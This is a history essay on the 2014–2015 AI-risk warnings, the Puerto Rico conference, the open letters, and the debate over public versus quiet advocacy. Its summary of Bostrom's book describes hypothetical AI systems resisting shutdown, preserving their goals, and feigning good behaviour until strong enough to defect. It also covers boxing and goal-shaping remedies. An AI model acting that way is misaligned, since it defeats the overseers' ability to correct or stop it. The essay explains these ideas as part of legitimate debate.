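# Did going public backfire? The 2014–2015 AI risk warnings and the case for quiet work

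## The warnings, the conference and the open letter

AI risk is the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people will escape human control, with catastrophic results. Before 2014 a handful of researchers at small non-profit institutes worked on it, and many people knew the idea only from films. In less than a year from the spring of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave warnings that made headlines in several countries. In the same period, about 80 researchers and executives met in Puerto Rico, thousands of people signed an open letter, and Musk gave $10 million for research.

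Some of those who already took the danger seriously had hoped to avoid this kind of attention. They favoured quiet work, meaning research and private persuasion without press, public campaigns or politics, because they expected publicity to do more harm than good. The events of 2014 and 2015 were a rough, unplanned test of that advice, without controls, and people in the field have drawn opposite lessons from it.

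The public warnings came in articles, tweets and interviews, which editors could headline however they liked, while the conference was a closed meeting. The open letter doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its drafters wrote it for researchers and then released it to everyone.

| Date | Event | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Article by Hawking and three other scientists | Newspaper readers |
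| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* (September in the United States) | Book readers |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk's tweets | Anyone |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk's "summoning the demon" remark | An audience at MIT, then the press |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking's BBC interview | Anyone |
| 2–5 January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | About 80 participants, no press |
| 11 January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Researchers first, then anyone |
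| January 2015 | Musk's $10 million gift | The conference, then the press |
| 28 January 2015 | Bill Gates's comment on Reddit | Anyone |
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | Researchers, governments and the public |

### The argument, and who was making it

The case for AI risk starts from the fact that people set a machine a goal and leave it to find the means. A far more capable machine might find means that nobody wanted. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) collected several statements of this argument for readers new to it. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held that "the strong realization of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". A machine with the goal of building giant solar panels might take the Earth apart to make them, with as little regard for people as builders have for an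 ant colony on the site. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave an example he called silly. An anti-virus program, made superintelligent and told to stop infected emails, could succeed completely by killing everyone and shutting down every computer.

These examples assume that a system can be very capable without sharing human values, and that it can become so capable that people can no longer correct it. They don't require the system to be malicious or conscious. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason for the second assumption. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn, and he called this process an intelligence explosion.

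Very few people were working on the problem in mid-2014. A year later, in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, counted fewer than five people who had been working full-time on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. He wrote just before a fundraising drive, when a story of rapid growth from almost nothing would have helped him. His count also leaves out philosophers and forecasters, such as Bostrom, who studied the danger without working on technical remedies. Still, MIRI described its own research team as three people even in 2015, and the field would still have been small under a broader definition.

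Most of this work took place at four institutes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates MIRI to 2000, when it began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Humanity Institute to 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened in Cambridge in 2013. The Future of Life Institute formed around the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 2014.

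Mainstream computer science had already paid some attention to AI risk. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. The 2009 edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned "Friendly AI" for the first time and cited MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. When Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014, it also set up an AI ethics board, which Timelines Wiki attributes partly to two of DeepMind's founders and two wealthy funders of AI safety work. So private persuasion had already produced a few results when the publicity began.

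### The warnings of 2014

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, began to speak publicly about the danger of AI in 2013. The following spring he and three physicists wrote an article for general readers. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as their starting point and warned readers against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. *The Independent* printed the article on 1 May, but an earlier version was already in circulation, and the blogger Eugene Wei had quoted from it on 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

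Their article in The Independent moved from near-term to more distant concerns, starting with autonomous weapons, then economic upheaval, and finally machines that improve their own design. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They compared the general attitude to that of a civilisation that learns aliens will arrive in a few decades and replies that it will leave the lights on. They added that little serious research was being done outside the four institutes they named. Only one of the four authors worked in AI, and the newspaper's headline featured another, Hawking.

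In July, Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The book opens with ways one might arise, including machine intelligence and copying a human brain into software. Bostrom then argues that a system able to improve itself might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in only days or months. In that case, people would have little time to react, and the first project to get there might gain a lead that no rival could close.

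Bostrom's case for danger rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unaltered and acquiring resources. Together, they imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding purpose could have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Testing might not reveal this, because a system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak and stop when it no longer had to. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

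Much of the rest of the book concerns what Bostrom calls the control problem. He sorts the possible remedies into limits on what a system can do, such as cutting it off from the outside world, and ways of shaping its goals. He finds weaknesses in all of them. The book is long and heavily qualified, and many people must have first heard of it through much shorter accounts.

Some of those words came from Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 3 August he recommended the book on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, he hoped that humanity was not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Readers shared or favourited the first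 tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, which also noted that he had invested in an AI company, Vicarious. The book did not come out in the United States until 1 September, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), so American readers could not yet check the warning against its source.

Musk made his most famous remark on 24 October, answering an audience question at a conference of MIT's aeronautics department. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* gives the fullest wording. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he added, the man with the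 pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Fortune's headline for Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, used the demon, while the headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) used the existential threat, and neither mentioned regulation.

Hawking added his warning on 2 December. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He was answering a question about the new version of his speech system, which used a basic form of AI. The news agency AFP reported more of his answer in Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). Hawking called existing, primitive forms of AI very useful, but he worried about a machine that would "take off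 on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. AFP compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

The two statements that spread most widely were both off-the-cuff answers to questions about something else or about AI in general. There is no sign that any of the institutes arranged them, though CSER listed both speakers, Hawking and Musk, among its advisers by January 2015. Anyone who blames or credits "the AI risk community" for the most public part of the episode has to decide whether that community includes two famous advisers speaking for themselves.

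### Four days in San Juan

Tegmark and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute designed the Puerto Rico conference on opposite principles. It ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute, CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped to found both bodies, provided money and organisational help. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The organisers kept the press out so that people would speak candidly, and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They later posted files from 13 of the 17 scheduled talks, but not from those by Musk and DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis.

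Such a promise matters most to people with a reputation or an employer to protect. In San Juan, a month after the *Terminator* comparisons, a professor or a Google executive could say that the worry had some merit, or that it was nonsense, without being quoted in the press.

The choice of hosts must also have helped, because invited researchers were hearing from the leaders of their own profession. The eleven-member scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Russell, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. None of the eleven came from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, the two bodies that had pressed the argument longest.

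The programme built up to AI risk gradually. Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and the long-term future, and the afternoon covered jobs and the distribution of wealth. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. They were told to leave questions about machines' goals until four o'clock. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was the only one of the four themed sessions that dealt squarely with AI risk. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars. Each full day also included more than two hours after lunch for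 "free play/breakout sessions on the beach".

The organisers wanted a list of promising research directions, so they did not ask participants to agree on how likely a catastrophe was or when it might come. Participants could leave with research to pursue, regardless of their opinion of Bostrom's book. Soares, who had arrived expecting to defend the idea that there was a serious risk at all, later called the conference the turning point of the year.

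### A mild letter with famous names

Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first draft of the open letter and of the longer research agenda attached to it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute announced the letter on 11 January 2015. (The institute's website now gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date, but its own announcement and CSER's copy of the text both carry the January one.)

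Readers who had seen the warnings about a demon and the end of the human race probably found the letter bland. Most of its text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is about successes in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars, and the hope of ending disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend research on how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". Few engineers could object to the letter's strongest sentence, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The words *superintelligence*, *extinction*, *danger* and *risk* do not occur in the letter. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, one early signatory explained that "robust" meant robust in behaviour and "beneficial" meant beneficial to humans, and gave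 as an example the prosperity of people who lose their jobs to AI.

The agenda attached to the letter went further, covering economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. By MIRI's account, it cited the institute's past work extensively. A researcher who signed the uncontroversial one-page letter could therefore also lend some credibility to a document that presented MIRI's ideas as ordinary research topics.

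CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on the first day, which fits Conn's recollection that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by its end. The total soon passed 1,000 and now stands at 11,251. The names near the top are more telling than the thousands that followed. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. The founders of DeepMind also signed, as did Russell and Norvig, Horvitz, Tom Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Jen-Hsun Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, reprinted the text as a *Letter to the Editor*.

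Signing the letter did not require believing that superintelligent AI was a threat. The letter asked for useful research and made no claim about superintelligence, so Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, could consistently sign it and then, in September 2016, publish an article headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The list of signatories is good evidence that leading researchers were willing to be publicly associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky in January 2015, which few people would have predicted a year earlier, but it is very weak evidence of their views on AI risk.

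Within days, some press coverage was more alarming than the letter itself. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's announcement, lists thirteen outlets that covered the letter, from the BBC to *Industry Week*. One of them, the trade magazine CIO, reported in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* that the letter addressed concerns over AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase the drafters had not used.

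Musk's gift was also part of both the quiet and the public efforts. He told the conference at its close that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and the institute announced it soon afterwards. Soares attributed the gift to how quickly AI researchers had taken up the problem, which would make it a product of the closed meeting. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book five months before the San Juan conference, so he hardly needed the meeting to persuade him that the subject mattered, though it may have given him respectable scientists to fund.

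### From Gates to the end of 2015

On 28 January Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, and that their intelligence would become a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". His statement was calmer than Musk's or Hawking's, and the only one of the three to give a rough order of events. In February Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

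In July, Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, presented the second open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Its signatories called for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Such weapons can do great harm while working as their owners intend, so the letter had little to do with machines that escape control. But it shared an organiser and many signatories with the January letter. By Conn's count, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it by the end of the year. Far more researchers signed this call for governments to ban something than the 70 or so who had first signed a request for more research.

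By then the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the closed meeting, was also seeking a wider audience. It held a dinner for journalists in San Francisco in June and joined CSER in September for a London event that drew many members of parliament. In October it relaunched its website, with the stated aim of drawing more public attention to AI and to other dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at a United Nations event the same month. OpenAI, a new AI laboratory backed by Musk and Altman, was announced on 11 December. Four days before the end of the year, the *Washington Post* ran an article arguing that the movement for beneficial AI had gone mainstream in 2015.

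## Why some researchers wanted AI risk kept quiet

When the warnings of 2014 made headlines, people who took AI risk seriously had already been arguing for several years about whether public attention would help. Those who doubted it feared ridicule, hostility from AI researchers, an arms race, partisan politics, unsuitable recruits and a loss of credibility if the alarm came too early. They made these arguments in scattered blog posts, forum threads and planning documents, and different people stressed different dangers. The clearest example of a retreat from publicity was MIRI's decision in 2013 to cut its public outreach, although the reasons MIRI gave had little to do with most of these fears.

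### MIRI turns from conferences to mathematics

Under its old name, the Singularity Institute, MIRI held a public conference called the Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In April 2013 it announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for self-improving AI with humane values.

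MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting outreach. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER were taking over the job with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". It cited CSER's press coverage in November 2012 as a successful example of what that prestige could achieve, which suggests that MIRI did not consider press coverage dangerous.

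The reasons for choosing mathematics come closer to a theory of quiet work. Arguments about AI risk drew on several disciplines, involved a lot of speculation and rested on assumptions that many academics rejected, such as the orthogonality thesis. But a mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem quickly and might enjoy working on it without believing that it mattered to anyone's survival. MIRI had some evidence for this, because Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. The open letter of January 2015 later had the same advantage, since researchers could support it without accepting the arguments about survival.

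MIRI also had a more mundane reason to stop running the Summit. Its *2013 in Review*, whose part on outreach appeared on 20 January 2014, traces the change to mid-2012, when the education company Singularity University offered to buy the conference. The sale closed that December. MIRI added that it would otherwise have kept running the Summit, so it is hard to describe the end of the conferences as a decision to go quiet.

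The same review compared two kinds of outreach. Direct outreach, as MIRI called it, meant telling people about the danger of superintelligence. MIRI's direct outreach in 2013 included talks at universities and technology companies, to audiences of roughly 15 to 40 people, and two events in the San Francisco Bay Area that drew about 65 and 75, most of them close friends of the institute. MIRI invited several well-known journalists to both events and was disappointed that no major stories followed. Indirect outreach meant teaching people about careful reasoning or effective charity and leaving AI for later. It relied mainly on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters and found that the story had become the most common first contact for people who went on to donate or do research.

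These results supported MIRI's choice, but they are weak evidence about publicity in general. MIRI looked only at how people who had become useful had arrived, so it learned nothing about people its talks might have put off. An evening with 40 engineers also could not show what would happen if Stephen Hawking warned millions of television viewers. MIRI judged the other half of its decision a success too. The research part of its *2013 in Review* estimates that MIRI published about as much work on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, though the earlier total was small.

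On 11 June 2014, a few weeks before Bostrom's book came out, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) announced further cuts to MIRI's outreach. MIRI was leaving most of that work to the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, and it praised the three institutes for their success with the public. It had heard that this success, together with Russell's conversations at AI conferences, was leading AI researchers to ask, "Okay, this looks important, but what is the technical research agenda?" This account was second-hand and suited MIRI, which was writing such an agenda, but MIRI plainly believed that other people's publicity was sending researchers its way.

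Some of MIRI's later accounts fit these documents better than others. In March 2015, MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) described the change as a division of labour in which each institute did what it was best at, which matches the reasons MIRI had given two years earlier. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), written after MIRI had returned to public campaigning, described technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but the 2013 strategy had called public outreach a major focus of its past efforts. People's memories of what the field believed before 2014 may also make the history neater than it was.

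### How publicity could do harm

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) gave the fullest statement of the fear of ridicule. A graduate student in pure mathematics posted it on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The post suggested that a listener keeps a rough running score for people and ideas instead of weighing every claim separately. When a speaker says something the listener finds absurd or self-important, the listener marks down both the speaker and the cause the speaker is known for. This can happen even if the claim is true. People who never heard the speaker then avoid the subject too, because they don't want to be associated with it.

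Most of the clever people the author had met at graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky did not believe him. They seemed less willing to think about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, than if they had never heard of him. From this experience, the author concluded that giving money to the institute probably did harm. By the author's account, Carl Shulman, a researcher there, accepted that the institute had done the cause some damage but thought it had done more good. In February 2014 the author added a note saying that the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, though the underlying concern had been legitimate.

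This argument is about poor spokesmen. By the same process, a speaker the audience already respects should raise the subject's standing. But the audience matters as much as the speaker. Hawking's name could make AI risk more respectable to newspaper readers but less respectable to AI researchers, who knew he was a physicist.

Researchers might also react to publicity by defending their field. Yudkowsky described how this could happen in a blog post about physics, which MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, dates to 19 June 2008. He compared two official studies of possible catastrophes: LA-602, a classified report on whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and a public review of whether a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could destroy the Earth. He thought the physicists who wrote the secret report had discussed the danger honestly,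 while the public review was an exercise in public relations.

Yudkowsky blamed the audience for the difference. When the public is watching, opponents of a technology can use any admission of doubt to demand a ban. Scientists who want to keep their funding therefore cannot "admit a single particle of uncertain danger", and they learn not to ask the question. He concluded that an honest study needed a classified project, a report written only for scientists and a delay of fifty years before anyone else could read it. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a professor who would discuss the danger frankly with colleagues might deny it to reporters who asked whether the professor's own work could end the human race.

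Readers raised several objections to this argument in the discussion headed *History is always for someone and for some purpose*. One pointed out that LA-602 could be frank because the military was going to pay for the bomb anyway, so secure funding might explain its honesty better than secrecy does. Another doubted that physicists who had spent years getting an accelerator approved would judge it fairly, even in private. Voters would also have to pay for dangerous research while agreeing never to learn the dangers. These objections matter for AI too, because researchers at a private company have a stake in its success whether or not the public is listening.

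A LessWrong thread called *MIRI strategy*, which dates from late 2013 judging by the new and forthcoming books it mentions, added a different reason why researchers might unite to defend their field. One participant compared AI with genetic engineering. Some campaigners wrongly claim that all genetically modified food is poisonous, so many self-described sceptics feel a duty to defend the technology, and its real dangers get overlooked. Similarly, a gifted MIT student who first heard about AI risk from an opponent of technology might reject the bad argument and decide that he was clever enough to build a safe machine. Another participant replied that scaremongering about food did not stop geneticists from understanding the risks of their own work, and might even give them a reason to study those risks so that they could correct the public.

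A related concern was that AI risk could become a partisan issue. A participant in the thread noted that during Barack Obama's first term, the US government was effective at limiting mercury pollution but not carbon dioxide, and thought this was because carbon dioxide had become a partisan issue. The comparison is suggestive, but cutting carbon emissions affects far more of the economy than cutting mercury does, so it might have been harder even without the partisanship.

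Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, had more general doubts about the public. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) exchanged letters that April about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work a person can. Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted a political movement to ensure that AI benefited everyone. Muehlhauser asked whether ordinary people could make wise decisions about anything so complicated, and thought that history suggested they could not. He then conceded that well-educated experts might do just as badly, which weakens the case for persuading only an elite.

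In the same exchange, Muehlhauser proposed two ways to slow work on AGI. One was to persuade the few scientists doing the most promising work, and he cited Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience. The other was to get governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. He also gave an early warning that governments that took this idea seriously might start an arms race and bring superintelligence closer.

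Warning people that superintelligence is dangerous also tells them how much power it could give whoever builds it. A cautious official might conclude from Bostrom's point about the first project's lead that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, while an ambitious official might conclude that his own country must build it first. A company founder could reason the same way. One LessWrong writer had two private conversations about whether to post about AI arms races at all, and decided that a discussion on the forum would do more good than harm. But the writer wanted careful agreement before anyone took the idea to governments, and was unsure whether telling them would raise or lower the risk, since governments that understood the danger might also rein in reckless developers.

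MIRI worried about the kind of people publicity attracts because of its own experience. In the institute's early years, Yudkowsky had appealed directly to the public about AI. MIRI recalled in January 2014 that this drew people interested in future technology, but that when he gave them basic arguments, most of their replies resembled free association. Muehlhauser wrote in the 2013 thread, "Pamphlets work for wells in Africa. They don't work for MIRI's mission." He guessed that a charity might need to hand out 1,000 pamphlets about wells to gain five active supporters, and 100,000 about AI to gain as many. These figures were illustrative, but MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which he said achieved nothing.

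The alternative was to choose the audience. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, who advised large donors, asked whether MIRI was trying to do useful research and attract the right community at the same time. Yudkowsky said that he supposed so. But a critic of MIRI warned on LessWrong that people who come for an interesting technical problem may move on to whatever problem interests them next, including how to make AI systems more capable. That criticism applies to quiet mathematical research as much as to publicity.

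The last fear was about timing. One participant in the 2013 thread worried most about "overreaction followed by a backlash of dismissal", which they thought would be far worse than obscurity. If people hear that a catastrophe is coming and nothing visible happens for several years, they may ignore the next warning even if the evidence for it is better. Another participant gave the example of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who had promoted the idea of an intelligence explosion so widely that many people no longer took him seriously. Others questioned the example, because Google had recently made Kurzweil a director of engineering and scholars had cited his books well over a thousand times.

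How much this fear should count depends on how soon people expect superhuman AI. A participant in the thread thought 30 years was a sensible period to plan for, and recalled that the typical LessWrong user expected superhuman AI only after 2100. If that was right, waiting a few years to warn people would do little harm. An AI researcher in the same thread expected it within 10 or 20 years, which would leave much less reason to delay the warning.

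### The case for speaking up

The thread had begun with an attack on quiet work by its first author, who could not understand why MIRI had not made a short, non-technical pamphlet or video and argued that this should be MIRI's top priority. The author expected that worrying more people would bring in more money for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The author also thought that a message that could reach a million people would do more good than another theorem, and that some mathematical results might even help others build AI sooner. Because the author had seen the danger after only about 20 minutes of conversation, the author reasoned that persuading people could not be as hard as building a safe superintelligence.

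Muehlhauser's pamphlet had failed, but the author replied that one bad pamphlet proves little about pamphlets in general, and proposed testing several drafts on the intended readers and improving whichever worked best. Another participant noted that MIRI had been much less capable in its early years, and that AI had been in the news much less. These objections are reasonable, since MIRI had tried mass persuasion when it was small and unknown, and had never been able to try it with a famous scientist's backing and front-page coverage.

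Supporters of publicity had their own example from environmental politics. They accepted that millions of unqualified people argued about climate change, but doubted that businesses would have invested in clean energy if the subject had stayed obscure. Hibbard gave Muehlhauser a longer list of public movements that had achieved something, including those for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control. He thought that if more AI experts spoke openly about the risks, young researchers and funding agencies would follow.

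Hibbard also argued that nobody could avoid politics for long. Slowing AI research around the world would take an enormous political effort, and he expected it to fail. Even if researchers discovered how to build safe AI, somebody would still have to make every developer use the discovery. An earlier LessWrong post, *The mind-killer*, makes the same point about existential risks in general. Almost anything that reduces them means changing what officials, businesses or large numbers of people decide to do. On this view, quiet work could only postpone the political argument, though the delay might still be useful if it gave researchers time to find something worth enforcing.

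Advocates of publicity also argued that the people building AI could not guard against a danger they had never heard of. The AI researcher in the thread disagreed. He thought the people who might actually build AGI already knew MIRI's argument and found it unconvincing, so MIRI should give them a proper technical case before it worried about anyone else. Another participant described a prominent researcher who supposedly accepted the danger, saw no way to prevent it and carried on with his work. If either was right, awareness alone would not make builders careful, and they would also need a convincing argument and something practical to do about the danger.

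Some people wanted a middle course called elite outreach, which meant persuading selected researchers, funders and officials rather than the general public. One participant thought that MIRI's ideas had begun to influence the mainstream through Russell and Norvig's textbook and James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, and that the next step was to win over senior academics before any mass audience. Some doctoral students were already doing MIRI-style research as a hobby alongside a thesis on something else. Doing it openly could have ruined their careers, but support from a few respected professors could change that. Much of the disagreement was about whether elite outreach or mass outreach should come first.

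### How common the quiet view was

None of the four institutes had a general policy of silence. By mid-2014 three of them were seeking public attention, with MIRI's approval. MIRI had itself tried and failed to get press coverage for itself the year before. Even as it cut back, it planned to publish something about the film *Transcendence*, because the film would bring it many readers. It also expected to help promote Bostrom's book, which it classed as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph. Muehlhauser, who expressed some of the strongest doubts about mass persuasion, listed "raising awareness" among the ways to speed up safety research.

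The quiet view was a set of reservations that some people in a very small field held with varying strength. It is hard to say how many people held them, because so much of the discussion was never written down. MIRI acknowledged in 2013 that most of the existing analysis of AI risk strategy had not been clearly published, and that outsiders had often been able to learn it only by talking to the experts. People who believed that publicity was harmful also had an obvious reason not to publish their arguments. Much of the written argument comes from MIRI and from LessWrong users, many of them under pseudonyms, and it is a poor guide to what Bostrom and his colleagues in Oxford said to one another. Shulman's 2010 opinion is known only from the account of someone who disagreed with him.

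The written evidence is also stronger for some fears than for others. Writers based their arguments about ridicule and unsuitable recruits on things they had seen happen, though only among a few dozen people. For an arms race and a political backlash, they relied on analogies with nuclear weapons, climate change and genetically modified food.

### From fears to predictions

Those who favoured quiet work rarely said what would change their minds. The table restates each fear as a prediction about the years after 2014 and lists evidence that would support it or count against it.

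| Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule makes the subject unrespectable | Researchers avoid AI risk, and those who work on it lose jobs or standing | Leading researchers publish on it and supervise students who do |
| AI researchers feel attacked and close ranks | Prominent researchers and professional bodies dismiss the danger to protect their field | Researchers outside the original circle start safety projects of their own |
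| Talk of vast power draws in people who want it | Founders or officials give the warnings as a reason to build AGI first | New projects have other motives and would have started anyway |
| The issue becomes partisan, or governments regulate it badly | Opinion divides by party, or hasty laws obstruct safety research | Parties hold similar views, and laws follow technical advice |
| Publicity attracts unsuitable recruits | Newcomers produce little, or move on to making AI more capable | Newcomers do safety work that established researchers use |
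| An early alarm spends credibility | Officials and journalists cite the warnings of 2014 as a reason to ignore later ones | Later warnings get a more serious hearing |

Some of these fears could come true without the others. Ridicule would make a race less likely, because a government that finds superintelligence laughable won't spend billions to build it first. Both could still happen among different people, if professors were embarrassed by the subject while investors found it exciting. More money and more researchers would be evidence against the fears of ridicule and hostility, but not against the fear of a race, and they could make a race worse if the new researchers ended up working on more capable systems.

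Hostility from AI researchers should have shown within a year or two, while a loss of credibility might take a decade of disappointed expectations. Several of the predicted harms could also have happened without any publicity, since companies had commercial reasons to build powerful AI and political parties can divide over almost any new technology. To judge whether the warnings contributed to those harms, it matters whether the people involved mentioned the warnings and whether they had made their plans before the spring of 2014.

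## Three verdicts on what the publicity did

People who later judged the publicity of 2014 and 2015 tended to do so by the moment they thought had mattered most, and seldom went through the old fears one at a time. Some picked Musk's remark about the demon and concluded that speaking out worked, because it made AI risk a subject people could raise in public. Others picked the launch of OpenAI in December 2015, or the celebrities who had become the public voices of a field they didn't work in, and concluded that the publicity did lasting damage. A third possible view is that the episode proves very little, because its most useful part happened in private and progress in AI would have led people to discuss the subject anyway.

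### Speaking out worked

Yudkowsky made the case for Musk's bluntness in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He wrote that the silence about AGI broke in 2014 only when Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book and then made his unscripted remark about "summoning the demon", not when Hawking published his "careful, well-considered essay", presumably the newspaper article of that spring. This reverses the usual advice to scientists, which is to sound measured if they want a hearing for an odd idea.

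Yudkowsky's explanation is that people who hear a speaker choosing every word conclude that the subject is risky to discuss. Hawking sounded as if he was trying hard to appear sober, so a careful essay can strengthen the taboo its authors want to lift. Musk took no such care, and Yudkowsky imagines the journalists rushing in to shout "A gaffe!" and then faltering because nobody joined them. AI had been in the news, Musk had a good reputation, and the public did not find the remark as ridiculous as the journalists had expected. Everyone could then see that a person could say such a thing and get away with it.

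Musk shifted what is usually called the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can voice without being treated as unserious. Yudkowsky compares AI with the American war on drugs. He thinks state ballot propositions help opponents of the drug war, but that they need a "serious" politician to call the policy dumb in public more than they need propositions or articles in *The Economist*. Few politicians try, because they would bear all the risk while other people got nearly all the benefit. The same reasoning could explain why worried professors kept quiet about AGI and left the public warnings to Musk, a businessman with no academic post to lose.

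Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI during the events of 2014, turned this passage into advice in 2022. He was replying to a Twitter discussion about why people kept building AGI if it was so dangerous. One participant thought nobody had made the case clearly enough, and another thought people resist any argument that their own job does harm. Bensinger disagreed with the first and thought the second explained only a little. He wrote that introductions to the subject already existed in every style, and that researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to losing their jobs. He thought the main problem was that changes of mind spread too slowly. Researchers who began to worry would usually not tell their colleagues, for fear of sounding like cranks or seeming to attack the field, so the colleagues could not know that anyone agreed with them. Bensinger concluded,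 "We need to throw a brick through the Overton window." He wanted people to say candidly what they thought about AGI and to spread the arguments much further.

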